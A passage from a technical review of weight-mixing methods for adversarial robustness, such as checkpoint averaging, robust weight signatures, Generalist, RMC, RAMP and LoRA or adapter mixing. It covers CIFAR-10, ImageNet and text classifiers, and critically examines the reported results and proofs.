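The best proportions varied with the type of image. On datasets close to ImageNet, the top mixes gave the nominally fine-tuned network a weight of 0.8 or 1. The ℓ∞ model mattered most for sketches, artistic renderings and Conflict Stimuli. As corruptions became more severe, the nominal network's weight fell. The ℓ1 model became the main component for pixelated images, and the ℓ∞ model for images with heavy JPEG compression.

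Croce and colleagues also replaced the robust networks with ones trained against weaker attacks. When the attacks had a quarter of their usual budgets, the separate mixes averaged 62.59%, and accuracy on Conflict Stimuli fell from 67.03% to 59.22%. Accuracy on corrupted images rose slightly. The researchers suggest that a collection of checkpoints for mixing might benefit from including networks trained with different attack budgets for the same norm.

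### Weights below 0 and above 1

Croce and colleagues mixed an ℓ∞ model with a copy of it fine-tuned for ℓ2. ℓ∞ robustness was highest when the mixing weight on the ℓ∞ model was 0.9 on CIFAR-10, but above 1 on ImageNet.

The quadratic approximation for losses along a line allows both outcomes. Its lowest point is at

w = ½ + [L(B) − L(A)] / dᵀHd

where dᵀHd is again the curvature of the loss along the line. If the two losses are equal, the midpoint is best. As B's loss rises relative to A's, the best mix moves towards A. It passes A when the difference in loss exceeds half the curvature.

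For example, if A has a loss of 0.2, B has a loss of 0.9 and the curvature is 0.8, the loss is lowest at w = 1.375, where it is about 0.14. The best w is 0.9 when the difference in loss between A and B is 0.4 times the curvature, and it is above 1 when the difference is more than 0.5 times the curvature. The results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may therefore differ only in degree.

The approximation is riskier beyond A, because there is no trained network on the far side to show that the loss stays low. The measured benefit on ImageNet was also very small. In Croce and colleagues' plot, ℓ∞ robust accuracy stays between roughly 57.3% and 57.8% for w from 0.95 to 1.3, a difference of about 25 of the 5,000 test images.

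A negative weight had a much larger effect on Conflict Stimuli. The five best mixes all gave the nominal network a weight of −0.4, so the weights of the three robust networks summed to 1.4. The best mix reached 67.03%, compared with 59.45% for the ℓ∞ model alone. Croce and colleagues suggest that subtracting the nominal network reduces reliance on texture, much as task arithmetic subtracts the effect of fine-tuning on toxic text. They did not test this explanation separately. The search did not go below −0.4, so a lower weight might have worked better.

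The same mix would probably do badly on ordinary photographs, where the best mixes consisted mainly of the nominal network. Extrapolation may still be useful beyond these image datasets. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* cites a 2025 method, Extrapolation Merging, whose performance kept improving beyond the interpolation range.

### Signatures for individual corruptions

A grid search becomes impractical with many networks because the number of combinations grows rapidly. Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Robust Weight Signatures*, tried to isolate the part of each network that protects against one type of corruption, so that a developer could add or remove it separately. Their 19 corruptions include fog, blur and noise, but none is an adversarial attack.

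They start from one pre-trained checkpoint. One copy trains on clean images, and another trains on images with a given corruption. Let b be the change in weights during clean training and v the change during training on the corruption. The signature is what remains of v after removing the part that points in the same direction as b:

signature = v − (projection of v onto b)

Suppose a network has only two weights, both starting at 0. Clean training moves them to (2, 0), and training on foggy images moves them to (1, 1). The projection of (1, 1) onto (2, 0) is (1, 0), and subtracting it from (1, 1) leaves a signature of (0, 1). Adding the signature to the clean network gives (2, 1), which keeps all of the clean training and adds the part specific to fog. Subtracting the clean weights from the fog weights would instead give (−1, 1), and adding that to the clean network would recreate the fog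 network.

In this example, the result is also a weighted average of three checkpoints, with weights of 0.5 for the clean network, 1 for the fog network and −0.5 for the starting checkpoint. Cai and colleagues also tried plain subtraction, but it did not produce useful signatures, especially when they combined several. The shared checkpoint mattered too, since starting both networks from the same random weights was not enough.

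By default, they keep the signature only in the five layers nearest the input. On CIFAR-10, this gave 84.9% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 75.4% when using all the layers. The table compares these shallow signatures with other methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10, VGG-16: clean (%) | CIFAR-10, VGG-16: corrupted (%) | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50: clean (%) | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50: corrupted (%) |
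|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 92.59 | 65.44 | 65.72 | 29.65 |
| One network trained on all 19 corruptions | 89.58 | 84.34 | 59.17 | 47.96 |
| Clean network with the matching signature | 92.59 | 84.86 | 65.72 | 52.84 |
| Separate network for each corruption | 92.59 | 88.97 | 65.72 | 55.97 |

The signatures appear not to reduce clean accuracy only because Cai and colleagues removed them before testing on clean images. For corrupted images, they always added the correct signature. Like the results Croce and colleagues got with separate mixes, these assume that someone knows in advance what kind of image the network will receive. The network trained on all 19 corruptions can be used without knowing this, and on CIFAR-10 it was only half a point less accurate on corrupted images.

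The signatures do save storage. The clean CIFAR-10 network and all 19 signatures take up 101 MB, compared with 1,178 MB for 20 complete networks. Signatures also transfer between datasets. Those from CIFAR-100 raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on corrupted images from 65.4% to 83.0%, almost as much as signatures from CIFAR-10 did.

A scaling factor α controls how much of the signature the developer adds. On CIFAR-10, α = 0.9 or 1 worked best for the strongest corruptions, while 0.6 was better for moderate ones. Clean accuracy fell gradually as α rose.

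Cai and colleagues added four scaled signatures at once, for motion blur, Gaussian blur, fog and low contrast. By changing the four scaling factors, they produced networks with different strengths, and they describe the loss of clean accuracy as minimal. The evidence is encouraging but limited to one set of four corruptions, and it is plotted without exact figures. These corruptions may also be easy to combine, because two are kinds of blur and fog lowers contrast. Cai and colleagues note that protections against dissimilar corruptions can conflict.

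### Random and learned weights

In *Mixup Model Merge*, Zhou, Chang and Wu (2025) present M3, which mixes two language models using a weight drawn at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A smaller α favours weights near 0 or 1, and a larger one favours weights near ½.

Zhou and colleagues tested M3, which chooses the mixing weights at random, on 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models fine-tuned for following instructions, mathematics and programming. When they merged the mathematics and programming models, replacing equal weights with random ones raised accuracy on the maths test GSM8K from 56.2% to 63.6% and the success rate on the programming test MBPP from 8.2% to 19.2%. The improvement probably came from moving away from equal weights, which suited these two models badly, rather than from randomness itself. They acknowledge that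 users may need several draws to get a good mix, so M3 is in effect a random search.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the mixes with altered prompts, although none of the models had been trained to defend against attacks. DeepWordBug introduces typing errors, BERTAttack replaces words with similar ones, and StressTest appends irrelevant sentences. The table shows the results for the mix of the mathematics and programming models on SST2, where the task is to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative.

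| Attack | Fixed weights: no attack (%) | Fixed weights: attacked (%) | M3: no attack (%) | M3: attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 57.68 | 50.92 | 78.21 | 49.20 |
| BERTAttack | 57.68 | 49.66 | 78.21 | 75.00 |
| StressTest | 57.68 | 35.21 | 86.24 | 55.39 |

Under DeepWordBug, M3 raised clean accuracy by more than 20 points, while accuracy under attack fell slightly. Choosing this mix for its clean accuracy would not have protected the model against typing errors. Zhou and colleagues measure robustness by the share of accuracy lost to the attack. By that measure M3 was much worse, losing 37.1% of its accuracy, compared with 11.7% for the model with fixed weights. This exaggerates the damage, because guessing gives about 50% on a task with two answers, so the model with fixed weights had little accuracy to lose. Under attack, both models did no better than guessing.

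M3 did much better under the other two attacks, but results for other pairs of models were mixed. The measurements also vary without explanation. On CoLA, a grammar test, the same fixed mix scored 45.54 without an attack in two comparisons and 72.87 in another. DeepWordBug and BERTAttack altered three words at random positions, so an attacker who searched for the most harmful positions would probably do more damage.

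Other methods learn the mixing weights. AdaMerging, as *Disrupting Model Merging* (2025) describes it, gives each layer its own weights, which it sets using the entropy of the model's predictions on unlabelled data. Low entropy means that the model is confident. Confidence is a poor guide under attack, because a successful attack can make a model confidently wrong. *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (2024) warns that minimising entropy may reduce robustness. Its method freezes the networks and chooses the mixing weights that minimise

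clean loss + λ·(difference between predictions on clean and attacked images)

The method needs only a few labelled training images, which it attacks with ten steps of PGD. The developer still has to set λ, which determines how much clean accuracy to give up for more stable predictions under attack.

### Choosing weights against an attacker

The finding that 100 images are enough may not carry over to attacks, because an attacker, unlike fog, can adapt to the mix.

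Testing mixes against attacks takes more computation than testing them on foggy images. A developer can use the same foggy images for every mix, but has to attack each mix afresh because the most harmful change to an image depends on the weights. If Croce and colleagues had tested their 460 mixes on 1,000 images with three attacks of 40 steps each, the search would have taken about 55 million gradient computations. One epoch of SAT on ImageNet, with the short attacks they use in training, takes roughly 12 million. An exhaustive search for the best mix could therefore take more computation than joint fine-tuning. A coarser grid of 21 mixes, tested in the same way, would take about 2.5 million gradient computations.

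Using a weaker attack also reduces the computation needed for the search, but it can lead to choosing the wrong mix. Suppose one mix withstands a weak attack on 50% of images and a strong attack on 40%, while another withstands them on 48% and 45%. A search using the weak attack would select the first mix, which is five percentage points worse against the strong attack. With hundreds of candidates, the search is likely to favour mixes whose robustness the weak attack overestimates most. A sensible compromise is to search with a weak attack, then retest the best few mixes with a much stronger one, such as AutoAttack.

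Attackers can also exploit a weight chosen to maximise average robust accuracy. In the invented table at the start of this section, w = 0.25 has the highest average robust accuracy, 48%, but an attacker who tries both attacks on each image reduces accuracy to 36%. At w = 0.5, the same attacker reduces it only to 41%. Drawing the weight at random, as M3 does, offers no protection once the developer has released the mixed network, because the attacker can test it directly.

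## Mixing during training: 2023 to 2025

Specialised networks can end up with very different weights, and averaging them once after training may then not give a good compromise. The alternative is to average them repeatedly during training. Each copy trains on its own task for a while, the training program averages the copies' weights, and every copy resumes from the average, so none moves far from the others.

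How often to mix is an important choice. Suppose two copies start from the same weights θ and each takes one step of gradient descent with step size η, one on loss L₁ and the other on L₂. With ∇ denoting the gradient, their average is

½(θ − η∇L₁) + ½(θ − η∇L₂) = θ − η·½(∇L₁ + ∇L₂)

The right-hand side is one step of joint training on the average of the two losses. Mixing after every step is therefore the same as joint training, and mixing once at the end is ordinary checkpoint mixing. Mixing at intermediate frequencies falls between these two methods.

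The earlier two-weight example illustrates the range. Its specialists had weights (0, 0) and (1, 1), and joint training reached (0.9, 0.1). The table shows where the equal mix settles if the copies take steps of size 0.05 and keep restarting from their average.

| Steps between mixes | Weights of the mix | Loss under each attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.45 |
| 5 | (0.81, 0.19) | 0.49 |
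| 20 | (0.61, 0.39) | 0.87 |
| Mixed once, after training | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.25 |

Joint training performs better here, so repeated mixing is only worthwhile if training separately has some other benefit. One possible benefit is that each copy can use the learning rate and optimiser that suit its task, whereas a joint run has to use the same ones for all tasks.

### The Generalist algorithm

Wang and colleagues built Generalist on this idea in 2023. It trains a clean learner N on unmodified images and a robust learner R on ℓ∞ attacks, and keeps a third set of weights, the global learner G, which becomes the final network. On CIFAR-10, training lasts 120 epochs and repeats these steps:

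1. Update N on a batch of unmodified images.
2. Attack the same images with ten steps of PGD and update R on the results.
3. Move G slightly towards a mix of the two: G ← 0.999·G + 0.001·[γ·R + (1 − γ)·N].
4. From epoch 75 onwards, replace the weights of both N and R with those of G every five epochs.

Step 3 is a running average in which older weights count for less over time. With batches of 128 images, a common size, G's previous weights make up about 68% of the average after one epoch and 14% after five. By each reset, G therefore consists mostly of the learners' weights since the previous reset.

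Generalist++, which Wang and colleagues published in October 2025, adds two versions. One replaces the clean learner with a learner trained on ℓ2 attacks. The other trains all three learners and mixes them as

γ₁·R∞ + γ₂·N + (1 − γ₁ − γ₂)·R₂

where R∞ and R₂ are the learners trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

### Warm-up, resets and the mixing ratio

Wang and colleagues start with a 75-epoch warm-up without resets, because learners that have barely trained could harm one another's training. They also vary γ, setting its value at epochs 0, 40, 80 and 120 and changing it linearly in between. The best schedule they found was (1, 1, 1, 0), which keeps γ at 1 until epoch 80 and then lowers it steadily to 0 at epoch 120.

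While γ is 1, the global learner follows only the robust learner, so the first reset, at epoch 75, overwrites the clean learner with robust weights. If the code follows the published algorithm, this reset discards everything the clean learner has learned, and Generalist would amount to 75 epochs of adversarial training followed by repeated mixing of two copies of the resulting network. The three-learner version works the same way, because it sets γ₂ to ½(1 − γ₁), which gives the clean and ℓ2 learners no weight until epoch 80.

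That would fit the earlier finding that a clean and a robust network mix well if both start from the same robust checkpoint. It might also explain why, in an ablation, holding γ at 0.5 throughout gave less robustness than the schedule (1, 1, 1, 0.5). A constant γ of 0.5 averages the two learners from the beginning, when they share little or no training.

Lowering γ earlier, with the schedule (1, 1, 0.8, 0.2), reduced both clean and robust accuracy compared with schedules that lowered it later. Raising the final value of γ above 0 increased robust accuracy and slightly reduced clean accuracy, as expected when the robust learner gets a larger share.

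Because γ falls throughout the last 40 epochs, checkpoints from different epochs have different balances. Wang and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best trade-off between clean and PGD accuracy on the test set, so in effect they also tuned the mixing weight on the test images. They chose checkpoints for the competing methods in the same way, but those methods probably gained less because their balance is not designed to shift during training.

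The reset interval had less predictable effects. As Wang and colleagues increased it from 1 to 15 epochs in the clean and ℓ∞ version, clean accuracy rose to a peak and then fell, while robust accuracy was roughly lowest in the middle of the range. For the three-learner version, they tried intervals from 1 to 7 epochs. Resetting every epoch gave better ℓ∞ robustness but worse clean accuracy and ℓ2 robustness, and an interval of 7 was slightly worse than 5. They attribute the poor results at 1 to learners having too little time to specialise. The running average may also contribute, since after one epoch it still consists mostly of old weights, so each reset undoes much of the learners' progress.

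Neither paper tests separating the learners at epoch 75 and mixing them only at the end, with no further resets. That comparison would show how much repeated mixing adds to ordinary checkpoint mixing.

Using separate training settings for each learner affects the results. With a learning rate of 0.01 for the robust learner, raising the clean learner's rate from 0.01 to 0.1 increased clean accuracy from 88.4% to 89.1% but lowered robust accuracy from 48.0% to 46.4%. Using 0.1 for both gave 90.1% clean accuracy and 41.9% robust accuracy. The learning rates therefore affect the balance between clean and robust accuracy much as γ does. In the three-learner version, the Adam optimiser worked well for the clean learner but made both adversarial learners less robust, so a joint run would require a compromise.

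### Results against two attacks

Wang and colleagues compared the three versions with joint training on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and perturbation budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255 for ℓ2. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ℓ∞ robust accuracy (%) | ℓ2 robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks only | 84.32 | 44.37 | 56.99 |
| Joint, clean and ℓ∞ | 87.34 | 40.06 | 54.97 |
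| Joint, averaging ℓ∞ and ℓ2 losses | 85.61 | 39.48 | 61.34 |
| MSD | 82.91 | 46.08 | 58.97 |
| Generalist, clean and ℓ∞ | 89.09 | 46.07 | 58.11 |
| Generalist, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 86.94 | 46.24 | 65.09 |
| Generalist, all three | 88.03 | 43.23 | 63.40 |

Generalist would become the methods in the second and third rows if it mixed after every step with the same settings for each learner. It beat both on every measure, by 6 to 7 points under ℓ∞ attacks. Some of this gain may come from the running average alone. Wang and colleagues argue that such averaging often fails to improve both clean and robust accuracy in joint training, but their comparison includes no jointly trained network with the same running average.

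The paper's "Union" column averages the two robust accuracies, giving 55.67% for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 version of Generalist and 52.53% for MSD. True union accuracy cannot exceed the lower of the two, so it is at most 46.24% for Generalist and 46.08% for MSD. On this network, Generalist's clear advantages over MSD are 4 points of clean accuracy and 6 points of ℓ2 robustness, but an attacker who can choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 may do about equally well against either model. The column's figure of 33.84% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 is not the correct average, since the two accuracies, 24.23% and 38.25%, average 31.24%.

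The advantage is more convincing on a larger network, WRN-32-10. There the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 version reached 88.10% clean accuracy, 53.29% under ℓ∞ attacks and 68.07% under ℓ2, compared with 86.27%, 46.65% and 67.12% for MSD. The three-learner version reached 89.66%, 50.62% and 63.44%, gaining clean accuracy but losing some robustness.

Some of the competing results look too weak. A WRN-32-10 trained with E-AT has only 34.77% ℓ∞ accuracy in this comparison. Croce and Hein's similar WideResNet-28-10, also trained from random weights, had a union accuracy of 46.4%, so its ℓ∞ accuracy must have been at least that high. The tests also disadvantage E-AT by leaving out ℓ1, one of the two attacks it trains on.

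Another row, labelled RMC, has the highest ℓ∞ accuracy of any method on the ResNet-18, at 48.32%, with 82.00% clean accuracy and 55.57% under ℓ2. It is unclear which method this is, because the bibliography entry is for Robust Mode Connectivity, but the text uses the name RAMP and describes RAMP's logit pairing. The row therefore can't be used to judge either method. Whichever method it is, its true union accuracy could be higher than Generalist's.

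On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues compared Generalist only with training on a single attack. They used three PGD steps in training and tested on 5,000 images, with budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 64/255 for ℓ2. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ℓ∞ robust accuracy (%) | ℓ2 robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 64.02 | 34.96 | 57.30 |
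| Generalist, clean and ℓ∞ | 65.48 | 35.88 | 58.66 |
| Generalist, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 64.92 | 35.86 | 58.98 |
| Generalist, all three | 65.38 | 35.88 | 58.94 |

The improvements are small, and the gain in ℓ∞ accuracy is about 46 images. The three versions barely differ, perhaps because the ℓ2 attack is weak. It lowers the accuracy of the standard adversarially trained network by less than 7 points. Its budget is about 0.25, whereas Croce and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 4 when they mixed finished ImageNet networks.

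None of these experiments includes ℓ1 attacks. Mixing after training already did about as well as joint training for ℓ∞ with ℓ2, but not for ℓ∞ with ℓ1. Generalist has yet to show that repeated mixing closes that gap.

### What the theory covers

Wang and colleagues give two theoretical results. The first is an error bound, which they state for any fixed weights θ and with probability at least 1 − δ:

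expected loss of G ≤ expected loss of θ + R/T + 2·√((2/T)·log(1/δ))

T is the number of training steps. R is the learners' average regret, where a learner's regret is its total loss on its own task minus the lowest total it could have had. If every learner masters its own task, R/T becomes small, and the last term shrinks as training continues. The global learner should then do nearly as well as any other network.

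The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, so that averaging networks' weights gives a loss no higher than the average of the original networks' losses. Deep networks violate this assumption. For example, the two tiny networks with swapped units each had a loss of 0, but averaging their weights gave a network with a loss of 1.

The bound can fail even when the losses are convex. In the two-weight example, both losses are convex, and for weights between 0 and 1, dividing the losses by 5 keeps them between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires. If each specialist stays at the minimum of its own loss, the specialists' regret is zero. The bound then implies that, after enough steps, their mix is about as good as the jointly trained network, but the mix's loss is almost three times as high. The error comes from Wang and colleagues treating it as obvious that the global learner's regret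 is no greater than the specialists'. It can be greater, because the average of two specialists may not be good at either task.

The second result, new in Generalist++, concerns stability, meaning how little the loss on a test image changes when someone replaces one training image. If learner a has mixing weight γₐ and its loss can change by at most εₐ, the bound for the global learner is

ε_G ≤ Σ γₐ·εₐ + C·Σ γₐ·‖θₐ − θ̄‖²

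Here θₐ is the learner's weights, θ̄ is the global weights before the current mix, and C is a constant that depends on how smooth the network and loss are nearby. The first sum averages the learners' own instability. The second grows with the square of each learner's distance from θ̄. It arises because averaging weights closely approximates averaging outputs near θ̄, but less so further away. This is a reason for resets, which reduce all these distances to zero.

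This proof is also flawed, because it assumes that two outputs with the same loss will still have the same loss after each is averaged with a third output. For example, with squared loss and a target of 0, outputs of 1 and −1 both have a loss of 1. Averaging each equally with an output of 1 gives 1 and 0, with losses of 1 and 0. Measuring stability by changes in the outputs would avoid the problem and keep the distance term. But stability does not guarantee accuracy, since a network that gives every image the same answer is perfectly stable.

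### Training a curve between robust models

In Robust Mode Connectivity (RMC), the 2023 method described earlier, Wang and colleagues join two specialised networks, A and B, with a curve. Every network φ(t) on it is a weighted average of A, B and a third set of weights, C. Only C changes during curve training, and the objective is

min over C of E [ Σᵢ max L(φ(t), x + δᵢ, y) ]

where δᵢ is a change that attack i permits and E averages over t and the training images. In practice, RMC replaces the sum with a single MSD attack.

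Training the curve for 100 or 150 epochs instead of 50 made the path smoother, but its best network was about as robust.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the procedure to cover three attacks. They trained one network against each attack, then joined the ℓ1 network to the ℓ2 network with one curve and to the ℓ∞ network with another. They picked a good network from each curve, trained it further against the attack that curve had left out, and joined the two resulting networks with a final curve trained on all three attacks. A variant that needs less compute fine-tunes the ℓ∞ network for five epochs to obtain the other two starting networks.

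The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under PGD, with budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 1 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Union accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under all three attacks.

| Method | Attacks in training | Clean (%) | ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ2 (%) | ℓ1 (%) | Union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | ℓ∞, ℓ2 | 81.61 | 48.57 | 45.92 | 35.64 | 34.37 |
| RMC, one curve | ℓ∞, ℓ2 | 80.90 | 48.19 | 48.63 | 38.05 | 36.30 |
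| RMC, repeated | ℓ∞, ℓ2 | 81.36 | 48.89 | 49.03 | 38.83 | 36.86 |
| MSD | All three | 81.35 | 40.14 | 48.58 | 47.50 | 38.35 |
| RMC, repeated | All three | 81.76 | 46.21 | 51.86 | 46.23 | 41.47 |
| RMC, repeated, cheaper variant | All three | 80.39 | 46.10 | 48.92 | 46.39 | 42.03 |

For three attacks, repeated RMC raised union accuracy by about 3 points over MSD, mostly by keeping more ℓ∞ robustness. For two attacks, repeating the procedure gave little improvement over a single curve. In all six rows, union accuracy is between 1 and 5 points below the lowest individual accuracy, so Generalist's true union accuracy might be roughly that far below its 46.24% ceiling.

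The best network against three attacks was at t = 0.93, where the mix is 86% B, 13% C and less than 1% A. This final network was close to B, at one end of the curve, but B had started from a network on an earlier curve, so much of the mixing had already taken place.

The main drawback is the computation needed to train the networks at both ends of the path. ERMC, the 2024 successor, avoids most of the computation for the second network by fine-tuning it from the first. Wang, Li and Hero report that this takes about 36% less computing time than training the two networks independently. ERMC also found robust paths for a WideResNet-28-10 and a vision transformer, and on CIFAR-100.

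The single-network version had slightly higher union accuracy than E-AT but did worse on ℓ1 attacks. Under AutoAttack, it scored 44.88% on ℓ∞ and 43.97% on ℓ1, while E-AT scored 41.41% and 47.82%. Part of the gain in union accuracy therefore comes from a more even balance between the two attacks. An E-AT run that sampled ℓ∞ attacks more often might have achieved a similar balance.

### Combining natural and adversarial updates

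*RAMP*, from 2024, mixes once per epoch and can treat each layer differently. It starts each epoch from one set of weights, f, and trains two copies for one epoch, one on unmodified images and one on attacked images. If these end at fₙ and fₐ, the two updates are

gₙ = fₙ − f and gₐ = fₐ − f

The method compares the updates layer by layer and uses gradient projection to pick out the parts of the natural update that should help the adversarial one. It adds these parts to the adversarial update, and the next epoch starts from the result.

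This is also a form of checkpoint mixing. If the combined update for some layer is a·gₐ + b·gₙ, the layer's new weights are

(1 − a − b)·f + a·fₐ + b·fₙ

which is a weighted average of three checkpoints. The proportions can vary between layers, so a layer where the two tasks agree can take more from natural training than one where they conflict. Generalist uses the same γ for the whole network.

The idea is based on a CIFAR-10 experiment in which 50 epochs of natural training before adversarial training gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training alone. The pre-trained network had trained for longer in total, although natural epochs take little computation.

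RAMP has a second component, a loss that is meant to stop training against one attack from erasing resistance to another. For CIFAR-10 it uses ℓ∞ and ℓ1, the pair with the largest sets of permitted changes. It attacks every image both ways and minimises

L_max + λ·KL(p∞ ‖ p₁)

L_max is the loss under the more harmful attack, and p∞ and p₁ are the network's predicted probabilities under the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. KL measures how much the two predictions differ. RAMP applies it only to images that the network still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, so for those images the loss pulls the ℓ1 predictions towards the correct ℓ∞ predictions.

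After one epoch of fine-tuning an ℓ∞ model, RAMP kept 14% more union robustness on the training images than E-AT and 28% more than fine-tuning on ℓ1 alone. On test images, fine-tuning with RAMP reached union accuracies of up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. Because the fine-tuning algorithm relies on the paired loss, these results support that loss more than they support mixing updates.

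A ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 81.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% union accuracy under AutoAttack in all three norms. Generalist's ℓ∞ and ℓ2 version has nearly 6 points more clean accuracy with the same architecture, but the two results are hard to compare because nobody has published that version's ℓ1 robustness.

### What repeated mixing costs

All these methods produce a single network of normal size, except the ERMC versions that average several networks' outputs. The extra computation is in training, and the table lists the number of training epochs in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Epochs in the last column take longer because each step involves several attacks.

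| Method | Natural epochs | Epochs on one attack | Epochs on several attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, clean and ℓ∞ | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Generalist, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 0 | 240 | 0 |
| Generalist, all three | 120 | 240 | 0 |
| RMC, one curve | 0 | 300 | 50 |
| ERMC | 0 | 160 | 50 |
| MSD, compared with Generalist | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| MSD, compared with RMC | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Adding a clean learner requires little extra computation, because natural training takes only about a tenth as much as adversarial training. Wang and colleagues trained the clean and ℓ∞ version of Generalist in 397 minutes on one graphics card, running its learners one after the other. TRADES, a joint method that penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images, took 414 minutes.

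A second adversarial learner roughly doubles the computation, to about that of joint training that runs both attacks on every image. SAT and E-AT need only about half as much because they run one attack per batch. RAMP also runs both attacks on every image for its paired loss, and its natural epochs add a little more computation. Developers with several graphics cards can train Generalist's learners or RMC's endpoints in parallel, which saves time but not computation.

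Mixing after training lets developers adjust the balance between defences without retraining. Generalist's γ schedule sets this balance in advance, so trying ten schedules takes ten training runs. RMC and ERMC keep some flexibility, because a developer who later wants more ℓ1 robustness can test other points on the finished curve.

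## Mixing defence adapters in language and vision models: 2024 to 2026

Mixing whole networks requires storing a full copy of the model for each defence, which takes a lot of space when the model has 70 billion weights. With adapters, the main network stays frozen and each defence trains only a small set of its own parameters. All the defended versions therefore share a starting point and differ in far fewer trained values.

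### LoRA and the strength of a defence

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 10, training adjusts 20,000 numbers instead of a million. The scale α stays fixed during training.

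Afterwards, the developer can change α without retraining B or A. If α₀ is the value used in training, then

W + (α/r)·BA = (1 − α/α₀)·W + (α/α₀)·[W + (α₀/r)·BA]

The expression in square brackets is the fully defended matrix. Changing α by the same factor in every layer therefore moves the network along the straight line through its undefended and defended weights. The defended network's share is w = α/α₀. If training used α = 8, setting α to 2 gives a mix with 25% of the defended network, and setting it to 10 moves the weights past the defended network on the same line.

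Combining two LoRA adapters needs more care. The average of the two defended networks contains the average of the products:

½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)

Averaging the B's and the A's separately gives something else:

½(B₁ + B₂)·½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Averaging the A and B matrices separately gives each defence's own product a quarter of the total weight instead of a half. The other half goes to cross terms, which multiply one adapter's B by the other's A and which neither training run produced. Suppose both matrices are single numbers, with B = 1 and A = 2 in the first adapter and B = −1 and A = −2 in the second. Both adapters add 2 to the original weight, so they are the same defence. Averaging their products correctly gives 2, but averaging the matrices separately gives 0 × 0, which removes the defence. Averaging the two tiny networks with swapped hidden units failed for a similar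 reason.

The two averages differ by ¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂), so they are equal if the adapters share the same A or the same B. Otherwise, the developer can compute BA for each adapter and then average the products. This average can have a rank of up to 2r, so it may not fit into an adapter of the original size, but adding it to W does not make the network larger.

### A mixing weight for each input

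Nguyen and Le (2024), in *ADAPTERS MIXUP*, apply mixing to text classifiers. Their method, AdpMixup, trains one adapter on clean text and another on text altered by a known attack, and mixes them in proportions that depend on the input:

weights = frozen model + β·(clean adapter) + (1 − β)·(adversarial adapter)

Rebuffi and colleagues mixed their clean and adversarial classification tokens in the same way, but used one β for every image.

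AdpMixup sets β from the entropy of the predictions, which is high when a model is unsure. It assumes that the clean model will be unsure about altered text. First, it records the clean model's highest and lowest entropy on 100 clean training texts. A new input gets the score

(highest entropy − entropy on this input) / (highest entropy − lowest entropy)

The first score is near 1 when the clean model is confident. The second measures how unsure the adversarial model is, using the range of that model's entropies on 100 altered training texts. β is the average of the two scores. For example, if the clean model's entropies range from 0.05 to 0.65 and its entropy on the new input is 0.20, the first score is 0.75. If the second score is 0.5, β is 0.625, so the clean adapter makes up 62.5% of the mix.

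When several attacks are known, AdpMixup calculates a β for each adversarial adapter and averages the resulting mixes. If the β values for two attacks are 0.8 and 0.4, the final shares are 0.6 for the clean adapter and 0.1 and 0.3 for the two adversarial ones.

Nguyen and Le tested the method on the language models BERT and RoBERTa using five tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Four of their attacks replace words and two change characters. The table gives RoBERTa's average accuracy over the five tasks when the defender knows the attack in advance.

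| Method | Word attacks: clean text (%) | Word attacks: altered text (%) | Character attacks: clean text (%) | Character attacks: altered text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text only | 91.7 | 49.7 | 91.7 | 59.3 |
| Trained on altered text only | 55.7 | 69.8 | 53.1 | 78.7 |
| One model trained on both | 89.8 | 65.6 | 89.2 | 71.6 |
| Average of two whole models | 77.1 | 59.8 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
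| Equal mix of two adapters | 90.6 | 66.7 | 90.4 | 72.9 |
| AdpMixup | 91.6 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 76.6 |

Averaging adapters worked much better than averaging whole fine-tuned models. The equal mix of adapters did slightly better than joint training on both kinds of text. Setting β separately for each input added another 4 to 5 points on altered text for RoBERTa, but only 1 to 2 points for BERT.

These adapters are small two-layer networks inserted into the model, not LoRA modules. Averaging their weights also combines one adapter's first layer with the other's second, so such cross terms are evidently not always harmful.

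AdpMixup's advantage against attacks the defender has not seen depends on how many adapters it combines. The next table shows RoBERTa's results against unseen word attacks as the number of known attacks rises.

| Known attacks | Equal mix: clean (%) | Equal mix: altered (%) | Joint training: clean (%) | Joint training: altered (%) | AdpMixup: clean (%) | AdpMixup: altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
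| 1 | 90.6 | 64.7 | 89.9 | 60.4 | 91.6 | 65.7 |
| 2 | 87.3 | 62.1 | 90.2 | 61.4 | 89.6 | 68.0 |
| 3 | 76.4 | 59.8 | 86.1 | 64.0 | 91.6 | 69.1 |

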